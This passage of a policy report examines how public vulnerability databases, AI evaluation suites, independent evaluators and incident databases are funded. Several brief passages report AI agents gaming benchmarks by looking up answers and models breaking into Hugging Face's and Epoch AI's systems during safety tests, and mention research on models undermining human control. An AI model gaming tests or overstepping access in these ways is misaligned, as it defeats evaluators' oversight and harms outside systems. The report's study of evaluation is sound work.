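At the start of June 2024 the backlog was about 13,000 records, and NIST had announced that it would clear them by the end of September. Because new records were still arriving, it needed to finish about 6,200 a month. The Office of Inspector General estimated that a fully trained team doing nothing else could have finished about 5,300. NIST never finished more than 5,000 in a month, partly because it also gave the analysts other tasks, such as answering email. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

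The backlog began in February 2024, when work stopped because the contract had run out, but restoring the old team to full strength would not have cleared it on time. NIST's lawyers complained that the evaluation ignored the rise of AI and the surge in reported flaws. Both trends may help explain why the backlog kept growing after that.

After CISA stopped paying for the NVD, it launched its own programme in May 2024 to add details to vulnerability records. NIST could have used this data to catch up, but it waited until March 2025 because its system could not show which agency had supplied a piece of data, and it did not want CISA's work to look like its own. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. This cost NIST about $200,000, which is small compared with the $3.8 million that CISA had withdrawn. The ten-month delay in using CISA's data was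 probably worse for users than the duplicated spending.

Even urgent records were delayed. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and civilian federal agencies have two weeks to fix anything on it. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 226 of these flaws and found that NVD analysts had taken more than one working day to add details to 34% of them. The evaluators chose the one-day standard themselves because NIST had never set a deadline.

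In April 2024 more than 50 security professionals asked Congress to investigate NIST's silence about the slowdown. When the evaluators later surveyed them, 75% of those who replied said they relied on the NVD less than before, though 80% agreed that it provided data they could not get elsewhere. People who sign a letter of complaint are not a representative sample of users, but their answers suggest that users were losing trust in the NVD and still had no replacement for it.

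### The NVD stops describing every flaw

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add details to every record in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST (2026) announced that its analysts had finished nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that new records were arriving faster than that. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said at a conference the same day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

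NIST now prioritizes flaws on CISA's list of those under attack, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets a 2021 executive order's definition of "critical". The NVD still lists all other flaws, but NIST adds details to them only if a user asks by email and it has time. NIST also moved unfinished records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which emptied most of the queue without completing those records.

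Some triage was sensible, since NIST could not have finished everything and many flaws pose little danger. But the new criteria partly reflect the payer's needs. If European hospitals use a program that US agencies don't, a flaw in it could wait indefinitely unless attackers start exploiting it or the program counts as critical. A lab or government that pays for an AI evaluation suite might similarly keep up only the tests it needs if its budget shrank, and let the others go out of date.

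NIST also stopped routinely producing its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already supplied one. The Office of Inspector General had recommended doing less of this work. The office's specialists scored 69 flaws twice, with different people working independently, and the two scores matched for only eight flaws. NIST replied that its own analysts get months of training and double-check every score, so the test may exaggerate how inconsistent they are. The office estimated that the change could save $800,000 over two years. The annual saving would be about 5% of the NVD's 2023 budget, which is useful but far less than the NVD lost when CISA stopped paying.

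### The CVE contract nearly ends

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president at MITRE, wrote to the CVE Program's board that its contract with MITRE would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones. The NVD takes its records from the CVE List, so it would have had nothing new to describe. Security products that depend on either database would have started to go out of date.

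Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and included an option to extend it to 16 March 2026. That sum paid for related programmes as well as the CVE Program.

CISA used the option late that night, which gave the program another 11 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. The agency was preparing for large staff cuts and had already ended several other contracts. A CISA official later blamed the delay on a broad review of contracts and said that operations had continued without disruption. Operations did continue, but several people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that this was not the first time its funding had been left until the last minute.

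The option to extend the contract made a quick rescue possible because nobody had to negotiate a new agreement. But only CISA could decide whether to use it, and MITRE and the program's users had to wait. An extension clause protects a program much better when the payer must give several months' notice before declining to use it.

### What the new contract fixed

CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract before the 11 months were up. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that the program appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a member of the CVE board, said the program had previously competed for whatever money was left after CISA funded its main work. The minutes of a January board meeting include an assurance that there would be "no funding cliff in March".

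The troubles of the two databases are easy to treat as a single funding problem, but they involve four separate failures:

- money that stops
- money that doesn't grow with the workload
- secrecy about the terms
- one government's control of a resource that the whole world uses

The new contract seems to have dealt with the risk that the CVE Program's funding will suddenly stop. The evidence is fairly good but indirect, since it comes from the minutes, anonymous sources and Allor's understanding of the change. A protected budget line shields the program only from other demands on CISA's budget. Congress could still cut that budget, and a future director could change the agency's priorities. The contract did not help the NVD, which is NIST's responsibility.

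Outsiders can't tell whether the money will grow with the workload, because the contract terms are secret. MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a Freedom of Information Act request went unanswered. "It's a mystery contract with a mystery number," a source close to the program told CSO Online. The 24-member board is mostly advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

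Some secrecy may be reasonable, for instance about what MITRE charges for particular staff. But people who rely on the program need to know how long the contract lasts, what happens if the number of flaws doubles, and how much notice CISA must give before ending the contract. A funder of AI resources could publish those terms and still keep staff rates private.

The US government's control hasn't changed much either. CISA remains the program's only government sponsor, and some European organisations are reluctant to send technical data to a system that the US government funds. The new contract may even make this harder to change, because it ended the emergency that led people to look for alternatives.

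### Who should run the CVE Program?

On 16 April 2025, hours before CISA made the extension public, several board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the program. They said that dependence on a single government sponsor had long raised doubts about the program's sustainability and neutrality. The foundation said little at first about its funding sources. A blog post on Energy Central later claimed that it had arranged more than enough funding to take over the contract, but CISA kept paying, so the foundation never had to prove this.

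The foundation changed its plans once the funding looked secure. Allor, who co-founded it, told CSO Online, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" The change shows how hard it is to organise a replacement for a free service that still works. Companies had a strong reason to support the foundation while the service might close, but much less after the government resumed paying. People who want joint funding for an AI resource may have only a short time after a scare to get firm commitments.

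CISA wants to keep the CVE program. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen, a senior CISA official who later became its acting director, argues that private organisations have conflicts of interest and would put shareholder value ahead of national security. Andersen concludes that CISA should run the program as a neutral steward.

Esposito and Zhang's argument about firms that pay for benchmarks makes private influence a serious worry. It applies less directly to the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit without shareholders, although large corporate donors could still influence it. CISA's claim to neutrality is also open to question, since it is an arm of one government. By March 2026 the agency had also had budget and staff cuts and had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. In October Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its work on tracking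 software flaws, was preparing to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

CISA's September 2025 strategy for the CVE Program includes a plan to evaluate ways of diversifying the program's funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. But other governments may not want to contribute to a program whose contract they can't read. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* instead proposes a global catalogue with more open governance, and with other countries sharing the cost. That would address the dependence on one government more directly, but governments would have to agree on who pays how much, and each could try to leave the cost to the others.

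The European Union has taken a more gradual route through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which became a CVE numbering authority in 2024 and has overseen other European numbering authorities since November 2025. ENISA now wants the same rank in the CVE program as CISA and MITRE. Europe already has about a fifth of the organisations that can assign identifiers, and a larger role for ENISA would shift more of the cost of training and supervising them to a European budget.

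ENISA also runs the European Vulnerability Database, but it is not a ready replacement because it uses CVE identifiers. If MITRE had stopped issuing records, the European database would have lost an important source too. Several databases give little protection if they all depend on the same organisation. European officials have reportedly discussed changing EU law to refer to an identifier that ENISA manages. This would make Europe more independent, but it could also give the same flaw two numbers, which is the confusion the CVE Program exists to prevent.

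Two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to write the CVE program into law through an amendment to the annual defence bill. A congressional staff member explained in Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* that the law allows CISA to run the program but does not specifically require it to, which makes the agency harder to hold to account. The amendment would have created a 15-member board to set policy, with permanent seats for CISA, NIST and the top-level CVE authorities. The other seats would have rotated among industry, academia, researchers and foreign governments.

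The amendment never got a vote in the full House. In July 2026, the Rules Committee, which decides what the House will debate, did not select it, Government Executive reported. The committee allowed only the amendments printed in its own report, apart from procedural ones, so the sponsors could not bring it up during the debate. After that, the proposal could become part of the 2027 defence law only if the Senate or the negotiators who settle the final text added it.

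Cerkovnik welcomed the idea of legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make the program slow to adapt. A law would also not have guaranteed funding, because Congress authorises programs and funds them in separate decisions. The amendment would have made it harder for CISA to drop the program quietly and given outsiders more power than the present board has.

| Plan | Money stopping | Money not keeping up with the workload | Secret terms | One government's control |
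|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new CISA contract | Much less likely for CVE | Unknown | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| CVE Foundation | Depends on how many donors commit, and for how long | Depends on the donors | Could publish its accounts | Would end it |
| Larger role for ENISA | Helps a little, since Europe would pay for some of the work | Adds staff for supervision | No effect on the US contract | Reduces it |
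| The 2026 amendment | Makes a quiet exit harder but provides no money | Requires a plan but provides no money | A stronger board might demand them | Adds foreign board members but keeps the program in CISA |

### Twice as many flaws

None of these plans contains a reliable way to pay for growth, which has become the most urgent of the four problems. MITRE and the numbering authorities had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year, about twice the total for 2025. In the spring, the highest forecast that Infosecurity Magazine quoted was about 70,000. AI tools that find flaws are a large part of the reason for the increase. If NVD analysts finish 42,000 records again this year, they will cover about 44% of the new ones and leave 54,000 without details, twice the backlog at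 the end of 2025.

In September 2026 CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records, covering the program's governance, software industry participation, data systems and record content. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly liked the aims but doubted that much would follow. Brian Fox of Sonatype wanted to see better data before believing in a new era of quality. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, pointed out that CISA could already publish many of the measurements it was proposing.

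Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, made the most specific criticism. A large and growing share of new records lack machine-readable identifiers for the affected software, and Alrich saw nothing in the framework that would change this. The NVD's applicability statements used to supply this information. CISA stopped writing them in December 2024, partly because they took so long, and NIST now guarantees them only for its priority categories. The framework therefore leaves out the slowest and most expensive part of improving the records.

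The government has also promised help from Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to coordinate the response to software flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts as saying that the official promises were overblown, although the programme might help organisations decide what to fix first. That would be useful, since nobody can patch 96,000 flaws at once. But an organisation has to know whether it runs the affected software before it can act on those priorities.

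Another response is to give more of the work to the companies that create it. CISA has announced a pilot in which selected AI companies will assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find with their own models, much as software vendors do for flaws in their own products. The companies would cover the cost of writing those records and could probably write them faster than MITRE. But they would not pay for the NVD's analysts, who would still have to add product details or leave the records without them.

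## Costing evaluation suites and red-team corpora

Adding details to vulnerability records is expensive because it takes skilled people a long time. AI tests need skilled people too, and some also need expensive computing. The estimate below is for a hypothetical nonprofit that builds a suite of 300 expert-level questions and tests 20 new models on it every year. It uses published figures where they are available and assumptions elsewhere.

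### What 300 expert questions cost

Experts have to write each question, agree on the answer and check that a quick web search doesn't give it away. Esposito and Zhang have pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and testing. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with scarce credentials doing the hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more. At the top of that range, a specialist who normally makes $100 an hour would get $150. If each question takes ten hours to write and review, 300 questions would cost $450,000. The ten hours and the $100 are guesses, and micro1 benefits if its customers believe that experts are scarce.

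The suite also needs a human baseline, which means paying people to take the test so that a model's score can be compared with theirs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous microbes, beats the median expert biologist. Without the baseline, that score could look poor. The experts answered only questions in their own specialities, which is fairer to them but requires recruiting people in every speciality. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, used 71 attempts of up to eight hours each by human experts. At $150 an hour, those attempts would cost up to about $85,000.

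The next cost is the software that gives the questions to the models, records the answers and scores them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes building a shared system to run nine existing tests. Before that, setting up a single test could take a week of someone's time. Upkeep was also a problem. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface, several of the programs under test stopped working. The estimate allows for one engineer at $200,000 in the first year and half an engineer's time after that.

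The expense of storing 300 questions securely comes from deciding who may see them, checking those people's identities and watching for leaks, since disk space costs very little. A reasonable budget is $50,000 to start with and $150,000 a year afterwards, mostly for staff, although a suite with dangerous biological content could need more.

If 30% of the questions stop being useful each year, the nonprofit also has to write 90 replacements, at a cost of $135,000, and repeat part of the human baseline.

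The last item is computing, and its cost depends heavily on the type of test. Labs charge by the token, a small chunk of text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the more expensive models of 2025, cost $75 per million tokens of output. If a model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, all 300 answers cost about $225. At that price, testing 20 models eight times each would cost $36,000.

It costs far more to test agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine agent tests once, or roughly $4,400 per model. At that price, testing 20 models eight times each would cost about $711,000.

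| Cost | Building | Upkeep per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | $450,000 | $135,000 | Ten hours each at $150 an hour; 30% replaced yearly |
| Human baseline | $85,000 | $26,000 | 71 attempts of eight hours; 30% repeated yearly |
| Software | $200,000 | $100,000 | One engineer, then half an engineer |
| Secure storage and access | $50,000 | $150,000 | Assumption |
| Computing for written answers | none | $36,000 | 20 models, eight runs each |
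| Computing for agent tasks | none | $711,000 | 20 models, eight runs each |
| **Total with written answers** | **$785,000** | **$447,000** | |
| **Total with agent tasks** | **$785,000** | **$1,122,000** | |

Upkeep overtakes the cost of building within two years for written answers and within one year for agent tasks. The real gap between written answers and agent tasks is probably wider, because each agent task needs a working environment, such as a copy of a website, that someone has to build and repair. If replacement questions cost twice as much as the originals, upkeep rises by another $135,000 a year.

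Published grants are of a similar size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, reports on its *Funders* page that it received $600,000 for computing in July 2026. Earlier grants included $200,000 to try out a new benchmark and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. The $10 million a year in the five-lab example would pay to build five suites of agent tasks like this one and run them for a year.

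### Why computing costs are hard to cut

Evaluators repeat runs because agents are unreliable. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, cites a customer-service test in which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a job needs the 25% figure, but someone worried about misuse may care more about whether any of the eight attempts worked, since an attacker can keep trying.

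The cost of a single evaluation run varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a version of the software test that includes images cost more than $2,200 for one recent model. PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

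More spending doesn't always buy a better result. The Hugging Face article compares two agents on one web-browsing test, one that cost $1,577 and scored 40% and another that cost $171 and scored 42%. The agents differed in both model and supporting software, so it would be worth paying for a pilot of several combinations before a full set of runs.

For tests with written answers, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models by using only the small share of questions that separate one model from another. For agents, the best published saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which would reduce the $711,000 to between $203,000 and $356,000. This method drops the tasks that almost every agent fails, which is fine for a ranking but risky for a safety test, where the first success on a very hard task may be the most important result.

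Falling prices reduce the cost of safety testing less than one might hope. According to the FAR.AI talk, a given ability gets much cheaper to run soon after it first appears. But safety testers need to find it when it first appears, so they have to use the newest models and let them work for a long time.

Sharing results would save money more directly. The Hugging Face article describes a lab, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests. If all four ran PaperBench on the same agent, they would spend $38,000 in total, and publishing the first set of detailed results could save the other three up to $28,500. The article promotes a common format for such results, so it is not a neutral source, and some repetition is useful as a check on the first tester. Still, a funder could reasonably require grantees to share detailed results with other testers.

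A lab can also run a test on its own model for much less than the public price. If labs covered their own runs, the shared budget for the agent suite would drop to about $411,000 plus whatever outside testers need. Outside testers should keep their own computing budget, though, or nobody will be able to check the labs' scores.

Red-team corpora add the cost of judging the answers. If an expert takes five minutes to decide whether each reply to 1,000 prompts would help an attacker, judging one model's replies takes 83 hours and costs about $12,500. Judging 20 models a year would cost $250,000. An AI grader is cheaper, but the price depends on the model. Grading one PaperBench paper costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with a stronger one. People would still have to check a sample of the grades.

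### Who pays for four existing resources

Inspect is free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The government pays for it through the institute's annual funding, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts at £66 million for all the institute's work. Two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, have worked with the AI Security Institute on the public collection of tests that run on Inspect.

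Anyone can use Inspect, so other projects don't have to write their own software. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite for testing AI research assistants, uses Inspect because it works with many companies' models and keeps useful logs. Publishing the software doesn't make it less useful, so Inspect is close to a textbook public good. If the institute stopped maintaining it, someone else could take over the published code.

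AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of harm. It was released in December 2024 by MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium made up largely of technology companies, which support it with dues and staff time. Half of the suite's roughly 24,000 prompts are for practice, and MLCommons put a sample of 1,200 of these online for anyone to use. It keeps the other half hidden for official grading. If a developer trains a model on the practice prompts, the model's practice score should be suspiciously higher than its official one.

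The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology lab work, many with original photographs. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which several labs and philanthropists set up together. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the largest US labs, now manages the fund. The Forum's *Annual Report* says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test.

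That test came out in April 2025. By July 2026 it had a second version with 279 questions, 107 of which don't need images. A grant that covered only the first version would have left someone else to pay for the second.

The same fund paid Nemesys Insights to develop a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the Forum wrote its report, the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether releasing them would spread dangerous information. At least one paper on the method has come out since, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it. Before this kind of work starts, a funder should agree on who will get access and budget for the review.

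| Resource | Who paid to build it | Who pays now | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK government | UK government, with outside contributors | Anyone |
| AILuminate | MLCommons members, through dues and staff time | MLCommons members | Anyone can use the public sample; MLCommons controls the hidden prompts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | AI Safety Fund | Unclear for the 2026 version | Lab safety teams, regulators and academics |
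| Bacterial biothreat benchmark | AI Safety Fund | Unclear | Access was awaiting a safety review |

The fund's first 12 grants averaged $333,000, less than half the estimated $785,000 cost of building a suite. The estimate may be too high, or grantees may have had other funding and experts willing to work for low pay. It would help a lot if funders published the cost of each finished test, including unpaid hours.

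### What secrecy costs

Esposito and Zhang describe a question's usefulness as the product of two numbers. The first is highest when the question's difficulty matches what the best models can do. The second is 1 − *z*, where *z* runs from zero to one and measures how far developers or their models have already seen the question or optimised for it. A question of ideal difficulty with a *z* of 0.75 therefore keeps a quarter of its usefulness.

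*z* can rise when models train on leaked questions. Agents with web access can also look up the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Keeping the questions private prevents this, and for biological tests it also avoids giving useful material to people planning an attack.

Keeping the suite private also changes who will pay. In the five-lab example, a lab that stayed out still got $4 million of benefit. If the suite's owner can refuse to test a non-payer's model, that lab gets little or nothing. A lab that pays its $2 million share comes out $2 million ahead, so every lab now has a reason to join.

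The labs that refuse to pay may include the ones that most need testing. The owner should therefore keep the right to test any publicly available model, whether or not its developer contributes. Free riders would get some of the benefit, since they and their customers can read the scores, but the owner can still reserve early testing, detailed results and help with fixing problems for members. University groups, which may be good at finding faults in a test, would need free or cheap access.

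Running a private test can also expose it, because the lab receives any questions a tester sends to a model on the lab's own servers. The tester can ask the lab to delete the questions, which requires trusting the lab, or run the model on computers that neither side fully controls, which costs more.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check a private test. Kapoor and colleagues report that an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark. Researchers could discover this because the tasks were public. In a private suite, the same mistake might go unnoticed for years, and the labs paying for the suite might not be eager to report a mistake that raised their scores.

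Esposito and Zhang propose hiding the live questions and publishing everything else: how experts write them, who the experts are, how the managers look for leaks, and when they retire old questions. This would help, but a description of the procedure probably wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the airline test, because finding it required running an agent that did nothing. The managers of a private suite should give a few outside reviewers the actual questions and publish each batch after retiring it. Two reviewers working 100 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $30,000 a year, a small addition to either budget.

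FrontierMath shows why it matters who can see a test's questions. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop the original test, and Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to much of it, apart from a set of problems held back for checking. That access could damage trust in OpenAI's scores even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. In 2026 OpenAI also paid for an audit of the data in the test it had funded.

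### Is evaluation a public good that governments should fund?

Esposito and Zhang conclude that public money should support frontier evaluation, as it supports the national institutes that maintain measurement standards. They recommend independently managed institutes with steady public or "quasi-public" funding and legal protection from the companies whose models they test. They argue that the private sector underinvests in evaluation, that replacing test questions is increasingly expensive, and that companies want to influence the tests.

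The underinvestment argument is sound, but it applies to almost any useful research. How much public money it justifies depends on the share of the value that private producers capture, which Esposito and Zhang list as an unanswered question. Their wage data show that hard questions are expensive to write, but not how much another one would be worth.

The paper calls a benchmark a public good because nobody can be excluded once it becomes a public standard, but it also recommends keeping the live questions private, which makes exclusion possible. Both can be true if we separate the questions from the results. The questions can be a club good that members help pay for, while trustworthy published scores are the public good. This gives a reason to split the bill, with labs paying for the detailed testing they use and the public paying for independent scores and outside review.

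The claim about rising costs is plausible, but it assumes that human experts have to keep writing questions near the limit of what models can do. That becomes difficult once models are better than the experts. Epoch AI is trying another approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which uses unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. No expert needs to know the answer in advance, and a solution is valuable in itself. It is hard to see how to do the same for deception or for help with biological weapons, because nobody has a program that can safely check whether an answer works.

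Public funding would not remove the risk of influence either. A government may favor a domestic lab or want good results from a model it uses. And a public agency can let a valuable service fall behind for years, as happened with the NVD. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that coordinated industry funding could also reduce the shortfall. They make a strong case against leaving each lab to pay for its own tests, but a much weaker one for choosing government funding over a consortium or a levy.

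### Who pays the evaluators

A well-funded test still needs someone independent to run it and interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues, who include people from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, write that organisations doing this work generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide do it full time. If there are 300 of them and each costs $250,000 a year, the total is about $75 million a year.

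METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI agents could escape human control, takes no money from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?* page, it also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, has written that it has to compete with the labs to hire staff. High salaries at the labs therefore make independent testing more expensive.

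METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the labs for its tests, research and engineering. It doesn't put a value on them, but they would be worth $600,000 a year if METR used as much computing as Epoch AI's grant would buy. A lab could stop providing them after a report it disliked. Donors could reduce this risk by giving METR a reserve to pay for, say, six months of computing at public prices.

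Epoch AI mixes its funding sources more freely. It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, and looks for partners who will let it keep full editorial independence. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. But most of its money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave about 96% of the roughly $50 million in larger donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts. This protects Epoch AI from pressure by the labs but makes it dependent on a single funder.

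Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a monitoring product called Watcher. If labs buy it, Apollo will be selling to companies it also assesses. A funder should ask any evaluator what share of its income comes from each lab, including product sales and free computing.

An evaluator that turns down lab money still doesn't have full control over what it publishes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Evaluators also depend on the labs for time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they often had to share one connection with strict usage limits. Paying for a bigger test suite would not have helped them much.

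### Proposals for paying auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits in which outside experts see a lab's private information and check its safety claims. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. The next level, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's word, is their near-term goal for the leading labs. Nobody can yet provide the top two levels, the higher of which would rule out serious deception by the company.

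When labs choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. Proposed safeguards would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that labs can't shop around for a lenient one, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Insurers, a pool of money managed by a regulator, business customers in high-risk fields, or a compulsory levy could fund the audits instead.

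One argument for insurers is that they lose money when an auditor misses a danger. Some of the paper's contributors work for a company that insures AI risks, so they have a stake in this idea. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, so a policy with a $100 million limit gives it little reason to look for a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The paper says there is little evidence on any of these alternatives and doesn't recommend one.

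### The access terms of autumn 2026

In September 2026, several AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. It also said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require cuts in a few categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

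METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, a much broader scope than the categories in the October announcement. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it means, which makes METR's financial independence from Anthropic more valuable.

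OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors and included rules on conflicts of interest and publication timing. The work is limited in scope and length. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, and that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

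OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but thought it had picked credible assessors for valuable work that nobody had forced it to allow.

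This sort of access matters because some dangers appear long before release. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught this. Apollo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the break-in happened during development, which supports it.

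Working inside the labs takes far more staff than running a shared suite. Apollo's six people working for four months comes to two person-years, or about $500,000 at $250,000 per person per year. Keeping a team of six at each of five labs all year would take 30 people and cost $7.5 million, nearly seven times the yearly upkeep of the agent suite.

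## Costing incident databases and getting reports into them

An incident database should cost less to maintain than an evaluation suite because it doesn't require expert test-takers or running models through long tasks. The main expense is editors' time. But a database also needs people to report what went wrong, and the companies that know most about AI failures have reasons not to report them.

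The AI Incident Database is a good case to study because its editors publish their working rules. Sean McGregor began it as a spreadsheet in 2018, and a small nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

### The work behind one record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the database's own summary of an event, which several reports can support. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave the number of reports in May, which works out to roughly four per incident.

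Anyone can submit a report to the database, and the editors also search for incidents themselves. In mid-2026 Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, came across AI-generated videos about an election in Kosovo and searched back through local news for earlier cases. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns that the resulting cluster partly reflects that search and doesn't measure how often AI causes harm in Kosovo. The database's contents depend on how many hours the editors have and where they spend them.

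An editor checks that each report describes a specific event, that somebody suffered harm or nearly did, and that the event probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without AI. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that counts as near harm. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked.

The editor then searches for duplicates by name, place, court case and distinctive phrases. A lawsuit over an event already in the database becomes another report on the same incident. If the event is new, the editor chooses a date, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and records which AI system was involved, who built it, who used it and who was harmed.

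These labels can be hard to fill in. In late October 2026, AI agents in a safety test run by a firm called Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 1828 and links to Epoch AI's account, which doesn't name the models or their developers because Epoch AI hadn't verified which were involved. The guide tells editors not to guess. The lab that built the models could probably learn the most from this incident, but it may never be identified in the record.

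Even dating an incident can be difficult. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. An editor also has to decide whether to record the scandal as one incident or thousands.

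Before publishing, the editor checks the title and description against the source. The record needs further work if a court rules, the company responds or later reporting casts doubt on the original story.

### What software can do

Software can already fetch an article's text, suggest which incident a new report belongs to, and flag two names that may refer to the same company. Editors still have to check the suggestions. If they merge two different companies by mistake, they can't undo it through the normal interface.

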